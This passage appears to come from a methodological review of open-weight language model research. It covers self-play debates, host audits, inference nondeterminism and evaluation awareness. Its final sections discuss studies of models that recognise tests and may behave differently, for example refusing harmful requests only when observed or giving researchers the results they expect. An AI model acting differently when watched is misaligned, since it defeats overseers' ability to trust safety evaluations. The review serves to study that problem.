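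However, no model could have failed this test. Suppose two models both have endpoints at 1 and 3 on a line. The centre is 2, and each endpoint is a squared distance of 1 from it. The squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so the score is 2 even though the models behave identically. Four of the eight models (Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5) scored below 2, which means the nearest rival's endpoints were on average closer to the model's centre than the model's own endpoints were.

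Other checks give better evidence. The models still separated when both agents had the neutral role of "discussant", and selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them three times. A second text-embedding model also gave broadly similar results. But grouping the endpoints by model scored only 0.066 on a standard measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1. For five of the eight models, conversations on different topics were also further apart at the end than after the first turn. The results suggest that each model has a recognisable manner late in a conversation, but they do not show that its conversations converge regardless of topic.

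### Which partner moves more

Ko and Geiping then measured how far a different partner moves a model from its self-play endpoint:

pull = distance moved toward the partner's self-play endpoint / distance between the two self-play endpoints

Suppose model A ends at 0 in self-play and model B ends at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 2 and B ends at 5. A has moved 2 of the 10 points toward B, a pull of 0.2, and B has moved 5 points toward A, a pull of 0.5, so A is *dominant* by 0.3. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 to 3, a contraction of 70%.

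In the actual debates, the gap shrank by an average of 23.6%, so the models usually became more alike but remained distinguishable. At the extremes, it shrank by 68.0% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano and widened by 1.3% between Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. The table shows each model's average pull and the spread of its self-play endpoints, which is the denominator of the separation score.

| Model | Pull toward partner (95% confidence interval) | Spread of self-play endpoints |
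|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.74) | 0.38 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 (0.55 to 0.62) | 0.37 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 (0.49 to 0.59) | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.55) | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 (0.40 to 0.48) | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 (0.33 to 0.39) | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.30 |

Claude Haiku moved least and dominated Nemotron by 0.54, GPT-4o mini by 0.51, Gemini Flash by 0.48 and Grok by 0.26. Its lead over Qwen was only 0.04, with an interval that includes zero. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but it debated only GPT-4o mini, so there is little reason to call it malleable in general.

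Random variation can also look like pull. Suppose a model's self-play endpoint is (0, 3) and its partner's is (10, 0). The model then repeats the debate with no influence from the partner and ends at (0, −3). This is as far from the partner's endpoint as before, but the formula gives a pull of 0.17 because part of the move is in the direction of the partner's endpoint. With 384 numbers per reply, this effect would tend to raise the pull of models whose answers vary a lot between runs. Ko and Geiping report a baseline for sideways movement but not for pull. Running self-play twice per topic and calculating the pull between the two runs would provide that baseline.

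The table shows the spread across topics, not across repeated runs, so it is only a rough guide to the size of this problem. The spread gives some reason to doubt the high values for GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron. The result for Claude Haiku looks more reliable because its endpoints vary widely and its pull is still the lowest.

The models also influenced specific traits of their partners' writing. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-20B, scored traits such as flattery, agreement and comments on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 out of 1 for comments on the conversation in self-play, compared with 0.12 for the next-highest model, and other models made more of these comments when talking to it than in self-play. Gemini Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen increased their partners' flattery the most.

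Across the whole set of conversations, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, while hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10. Two models can therefore become more alike because both become friendlier, without either adopting the other's habits.

More agreeable language did not always mean agreement on the topic. After every turn, each agent rated six statements from 1 to 5, a format with the same weaknesses as a political quiz. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral ratings whichever side they were assigned. GPT sometimes went from opposing a position to supporting it, while Grok kept a strongly supportive stance. Grok's replies could resemble its partner's even while the two agents' ratings stayed far apart.

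Of the seven models in the table, Nemotron is open-weight and five are closed. The seventh is labelled only "Qwen 3.5" in the results tables, which could mean either the downloadable Qwen 3.5 9B or the hosted Qwen 3.5 Flash, since the study's list of models includes both. None of the measurements required the subjects' weights. Public weights were more useful for the scoring, since the judge and the text-embedding models can both be downloaded.

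### An exploratory survey of end states

A more informal study, posted on an online forum in 2026, covered a wider range of models. Two copies of each model talked to each other for 30 turns, starting from one of five prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way whichever prompt was used. Claude models wrote about stillness and letting the conversation rest, GPT-5.2 designed systems and rules, and Grok 4.1 Fast produced strings of invented words.

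The openings may have encouraged some of this, since they all invite free exploration. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, it began normally but still ended in a loop. They then added a system prompt that forbade its usual subjects. In three runs it stayed on climbing, but by the late turns it was analysing chains of failures much as it normally analyses technical protocols.

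The researchers also tested OLMo 3 at several stages of its training. At one checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, every conversation settled into two messages repeated word for word. After preference optimisation, the conversations were more varied. At one checkpoint late in reinforcement learning, four of the five conversations ended in short, meditative messages. Later training can therefore greatly change how conversations end, although some of these differences may be due to chance because there were only five conversations per checkpoint.

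One reader questioned whether the published transcripts matched the stated system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". In the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations, the models seemed to treat the exchange from the start as one between two AI instances, and the reader suspected that the researchers had used a different prompt that was still in their code. The reply answered the reader's other questions but not this one, and it quoted a message in which Claude wrote that "the setup described it as a conversation between two AI instances", which supports the objection. If the prompt did include this information, it is less surprising that the models discussed AI consciousness. The survey is useful for generating hypotheses, but it needs to be repeated with verified prompts and more runs.

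### Interaction or each model's own defaults

Two models can end up in a loop because each one amplifies what the other writes. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most of the 25-turn conversations ended with each model repeating the other's last message, although 15 never entered a loop. But a model may also tend to return to certain subjects and phrases even without a partner.

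In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) studied what models write without a topic or a conversation partner. They gave 16 open-weight models 36 short openings (such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.") and collected 16,000 texts from each model. They chose open-weight models to rule out hidden system prompts and filters. They left out the chat template because with it the models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss.

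The model families differed clearly in the subjects they wrote about. Programming and mathematics made up 52% of the GPT-OSS texts. Llama wrote literature most often (9.1%), and Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models studied, assigned the subject labels, but labels from two closed models on a sample of the texts showed the same broad pattern.

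A simple classifier could identify the model family from a single text 80% of the time. Different models could therefore occupy separate regions, as they did in the self-play debates, even if the two copies had no effect on each other. The gradual separation over 20 turns is somewhat harder to explain this way, but a model writing a long text alone might also move toward its usual subjects.

Repetition also occurs without a partner. Kwon and Zou counted a text as repetitive if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and filled at least 5% of the text. Overall, 6.8% of texts were repetitive, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and the repetition nearly always continued to the length limit. In one example, GPT-OSS wrote both sides of a polite farewell, repeatedly thanking and welcoming an imaginary partner.

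These results show that models can have strong preferences and fall into loops without a partner, but they do not show what causes the end states in conversations. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver with the chat template, but also chose mirrors, architects and currency without the template. A model's defaults in plain text may therefore differ from its defaults in a chat.

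The mixed-play debates provide the best evidence that interaction matters, because a model's traits changed with its partner. They do not reveal how much of a self-play end state comes from interaction, since both copies have the same defaults. A direct control would give one model the same opening, chat template and amount of text in three conditions:

- **Alone:** the model receives only "Continue" after each passage.
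- **Recorded partner:** it receives messages from an earlier conversation, which do not respond to what it writes.
- **Live partner:** it talks to another copy of itself.

The recorded messages should come from conversations that did not reach the end state under study, because otherwise the messages themselves could introduce that state. The table shows where each explanation predicts that an end state such as talk of cosmic unity would appear.

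| Explanation | Alone | Recorded partner | Live partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own defaults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading messages from another speaker | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each copy amplifying the other | No | No | Yes |

The answer could be a mixture, so researchers should compare how often and how soon the state appears in each condition. They should also try several neutral messages besides "Continue", since even that word may encourage a model to repeat itself.

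The comparison would be most precise with an open-weight model, because the model stays fixed throughout. Researchers could also test whether the end state withstands small disturbances, as the definition requires. After ten turns, they would copy the conversation, insert an unrelated message into one copy and let both continue. If the two copies converged again across many trials with different starting topics, the end state would behave like an attractor in the mathematical sense.

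## Two hidden influences on results: hosting and the recognition of tests

Many researchers rent access to the largest open-weight models, as with Qwen3-235B in the collective-risk game, which ran on a hosted service. The host may change the model without notice, which can bring back part of the versioning problem. The software that runs the weights also affects the answers, even on a researcher's own machine.

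The prompt can also affect results. Questionnaires and economic games look like tests, and a model that recognises a test may not answer as it would in ordinary use.

### Checking a hosted model against its published weights

A host can save money by storing the weights at lower precision, and its customers may not know. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check a host using only the text it returns. The researcher samples answers to the same prompts from the host and from the published weights, then tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

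The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and compares the matches within each set with the matches between the sets:

distance = average matches within the local set + average matches within the hosted set − 2 × average matches between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, an answer should match the other set about as well as it matches its own, so the distance should be close to zero.

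Suppose each word is one token, and each source answers a question about breakfast twice.

| Source | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy | I like green tea | I like black tea |
| Host | I drink strong coffee | I drink black coffee |

The two local answers match at three positions, and so do the two hosted ones. Of the four pairs of one local and one hosted answer, three match only on "I" and the fourth also matches on "black", for an average of 1.25 matches. The distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.25 = 3.5.

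To see whether 3.5 is unusually large, the researcher shuffles the four answers into new groups of two and repeats the calculation. The only two other groupings give distances of −1 and −2.5. The real grouping gives the largest of the three distances, but that would happen a third of the time even if both sources ran the same model, so four answers are far too few to show that the models differ.

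In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each and detected quantization or a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written) in a median of 77.4% of audits. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It often detected light fine-tuning, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

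The team then audited 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Since hosts return text rather than tokens, the audit compared characters, which makes differences harder to detect. A version failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed. According to the paper, the team shared no results with any host before publication.

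Three of the 11 failures appeared only on coding problems or general instructions, not on Wikipedia text. Researchers should therefore audit a host with prompts from their own experiment. A failure shows that the answers differ, but not why they differ or how much the difference matters. The distance between two hosts' answers was only moderately related to the difference in their scores on coding problems (R² = 0.39).

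The hosts may have changed in the two years since these results. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied data from the last quarter of 2025 and found that hosts of the same model charged similar prices but differed in speed, in the maximum length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. They did not check the answers against the published weights, so they cannot tell whether the failure rate has changed since 2024. Several of the researchers work for the company whose service supplied the data.

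The differences they found could still distort an experiment. Some hosts returned empty answers with a success code, so a program that counts empty answers as refusals would record a server fault as the model's behaviour. A lower length limit could prevent a long multi-agent game from finishing, or remove its early rounds if the software cuts the text to fit.

Newer audits also try to avoid false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest hosts use different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, so a strict test of equality could flag a host that runs the right weights. *API-TAIL* instead measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer, and looks for answers that remain unlikely across temperatures. This can expose a host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

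Passing an audit does not prove that a host is serving the expected version of a model. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit's ability to tell a 4-bit copy from a 16-bit one depends on the prompts and the model. The most direct check for a behavioural experiment is to repeat part of it on a local copy or, if the model is too large, with a second host.

### The same weights in different software

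Running a model locally removes the host's influence, but the software that runs the model can still affect results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models with six programs. They kept the 16-bit precision, prompts and graphics card the same, used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time.

The largest gap was on a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved 78.5% of them in the reference program, Hugging Face's transformers, but only 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Much of the gap came from two default settings:

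- Ollama added a marker for the start of a text, even when the researchers told it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points.
- Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points.

The extra marker alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8.3 points. It did not affect Qwen3 4B, because that model's chat template does not use the marker. An error in the template can therefore look like a difference between models.

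Small differences in average scores can also hide larger changes in individual answers. Ollama and the reference program disagreed on 27% of DeepSeek's answers to the mathematics problems, including cases where both answers were wrong. DeepSeek's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safety training also varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. A repetition penalty would be a particular problem in the conversations between models described earlier, because it discourages the loops those researchers were looking for.

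### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Even at temperature zero, which should make answers repeatable, the same prompt can give different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the tokens' scores vary slightly.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, then does the same again and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

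Servers process several requests together in a *batch*. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which numbers are added. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but a user can still get different answers because each request is processed in a different batch.

Such tiny changes matter when two tokens have almost the same score, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. If "Yes" scores only slightly higher than "No", a rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from the new word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible for those near 0 or 1. Rounding differences are therefore much less likely to change the answer of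 a model with a clear stance than that of one that is nearly undecided.

Sending one request at a time removes the effect of batching, but the program may still reuse stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. This reuse also changes the order of addition, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that quantization makes the resulting differences larger. Some programs offer a mode that keeps the order fixed, but it is slow. In one example from *LLM-42* (2026), making a single request repeatable cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%.

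Experiments that read activations seem less affected by hosting. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) supports an earlier finding that batch size barely changes a model's activations on the prompt.

Quantization also affects the answers. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software has to round each weight. If the available values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.66 and 0.74 both become 0.7. Unlike batching, this rounding changes the model in the same way on every run. Averaging many runs therefore reduces the noise from batching, but not the effects of quantization, a wrong template or a repetition penalty.

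### What to record

Most of these settings are easy to report, but researchers often leave them out. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers and identified 9,018 in which researchers had run open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 that did not link to code, only 36% named the software that ran the model. The table summarises what the team recommends reporting.

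| How the researcher runs the model | What to report |
|---|---|
| On their own machine | Software and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, decoding settings, handling of the chat template, and optimisations such as caching |
| Through one host | Host, exact model name, date, all settings, and any version code the host returns |
| Through a service that chooses among hosts | The service's version and its rule for choosing, the host and model that answered each request, and whether failed requests were retried or went elsewhere |

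The exact file matters because many people download a quantized copy made by someone else. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents copies in public registries that do not work at all.

Pape and colleagues also advise researchers to publish the score for every question and to report variation between repeated runs in one program separately from variation between programs. If a program shifts all the answers, researchers can detect this only by comparing it with a second program.

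### Recognising a test

People in psychology experiments sometimes guess what the researcher wants and behave accordingly. Language models may also change their behaviour when they can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. This matters most for safety tests, since a model might refuse harmful requests during a test and comply with them elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading closed model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

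With open weights, researchers can look for this recognition even when the model does not mention it. They train a probe to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, much as the truth classifiers in the consciousness experiments distinguish true answers from false ones.

They usually report the probe's success as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If three test prompts score 5, 3 and 2, and two ordinary prompts score 4 and 1, the test prompt scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

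### Whether larger models recognise tests better

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used 203 contrasting examples to train a probe at every layer of each model, then applied the probes to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of which resemble tests. For each model, they kept the best layer and measured how far its probe's AUROC was from 0.5. They report that this distance follows a power law, in which each doubling of a model's size multiplies the distance by the same factor. If so, developers could forecast how well future models will recognise tests.

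The evidence for a scaling law is weak. The paper counts 15 models but names only ten in the four families it analyses, and only one family, Gemma 3, has more than two sizes. The researchers excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous and did not rise with size, which removed the clearest counterexample. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so choosing the best layer gives them more chances of a high score. The chat template also affected the results, since GPT-OSS-20B showed a much stronger signal with its default template than with two alternatives.

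In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the test with 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use.

| Model | Best probe's AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
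| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The signal rises and falls in Qwen and declines with size in Gemma. With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the smaller changes in Qwen could be noise, but Gemma's decline is much too large for that. Manek also found no sign that the models had memorised the prompts, which weakens one reason for excluding Qwen. The newer study shows that no single law covers all families, but it does not show that the original measurements were wrong, because the two studies tested different generations of Gemma and Llama.

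In several models, the probe separates the prompts well while the model's answers are no better than guessing. Gemma 2 2B is at least a partial exception to the abstract's claim that the probe signal is consistently stronger than the behaviour, since it has the best answers of any model and an ordinary probe score.

A much broader study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), also found that size matters little. In it, 37 open-weight models judged whether conversations came from tests. A tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07, while instruction training raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier work.

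### Recognising a test or recognising a format

Tests often use multiple choice and fixed templates, while people type requests more casually. A probe that seems to detect tests may therefore be detecting their format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by covering both tests and ordinary requests, each in both test-like and casual formats.

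| | From a test | From ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Test format | A multiple-choice exam question | A user's request rewritten as an exam question |
| Casual format | A test item that reads like conversation | A user's request as typed |

According to Nayan and colleagues' summary of this work, probes trained in the usual way mostly tracked the format, although a more balanced set of training examples recovered some signal about the prompt's purpose. When Nayan and colleagues used the same four-way design on the models' own judgments, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

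Nayan and colleagues still conclude that models internally represent the difference between test prompts and ordinary prompts, because a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they reworded the prompts. But rewording a prompt doesn't change its subject. If the two kinds of prompt cover different subjects, the probe could be distinguishing them by subject alone.

### Whether the signal changes behaviour

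A probe with a high AUROC can detect a signal that the model doesn't use. Heidari and colleagues found probes with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open-weight models they tested. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, an LLM judge found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Such mentions were hardly more common for the prompts with the strongest probe signal. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than with random directions. A model could also behave differently without mentioning the test, so researchers have to change something and measure the effect on behaviour.

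The simplest method is to change the prompt. Nayan and colleagues added different framings to 200 harmful requests and gave them to 35 models. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests without any framing, 13.2% when warned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Better behaviour under observation would explain the first drop but not the second, larger one. The models may have become more cautious because both framings stressed that the answer mattered.

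The wording of such cues matters a great deal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt is framed as an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. A deployed model can still be tested. Prompt changes also worked better than steering in this model.

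Steering experiments have produced conflicting safety results. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B toward "evaluation" at three layers, harmful requests succeeded more often, and steering toward "deployment" made them succeed less often. The change was 7.5 percentage points, and steering in random directions had no such effect. People fear the opposite pattern, in which a model behaves well only in tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found the more expected pattern in QwQ-32B, which refused fewer harmful requests when its signal for recognising tests was suppressed.

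Feng and colleagues also found a reason to distrust both kinds of result. In QwQ-32B, refusals fell even in answers that never mentioned a test, and the loss of mentions of tests explained only 4% to 10% of the decrease. About half of the decrease arose because the parts of the model involved in recognising tests also contribute directly to refusal.

Suppose the first number in an activation represents recognition of a test and the second represents caution. If the test prompts used to build the direction were also riskier than the ordinary ones, the difference between the two mean activations might be (2, 1). Subtracting it from an activation of (3, 2) leaves (1, 1). The model becomes less cautious, but this does not show that recognising a test had made it cautious, because the subtraction lowered caution directly.

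Sycophancy could also influence results. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A model that recognises a test may be trying to please the researcher by giving the expected result, without necessarily hiding anything.

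The experiments on stance, games and risk-taking face the same uncertainty, because their prompts often look like tests. In the collective-risk game, four of the five models contributed money even when there was no risk, perhaps because they recognised a test of cooperation. Researchers could present the same payoffs as a standard game and as a budgeting task for a software agent, and write each version in both a formal and a casual style. If zero-risk contributions were lower in the budgeting task in both styles, recognition of the game would be a likely cause of the higher contributions in the standard version. With access to Qwen's weights, researchers could then suppress the test signal without changing the model's general tendency to cooperate, and compare the effect with that of suppressing random directions.
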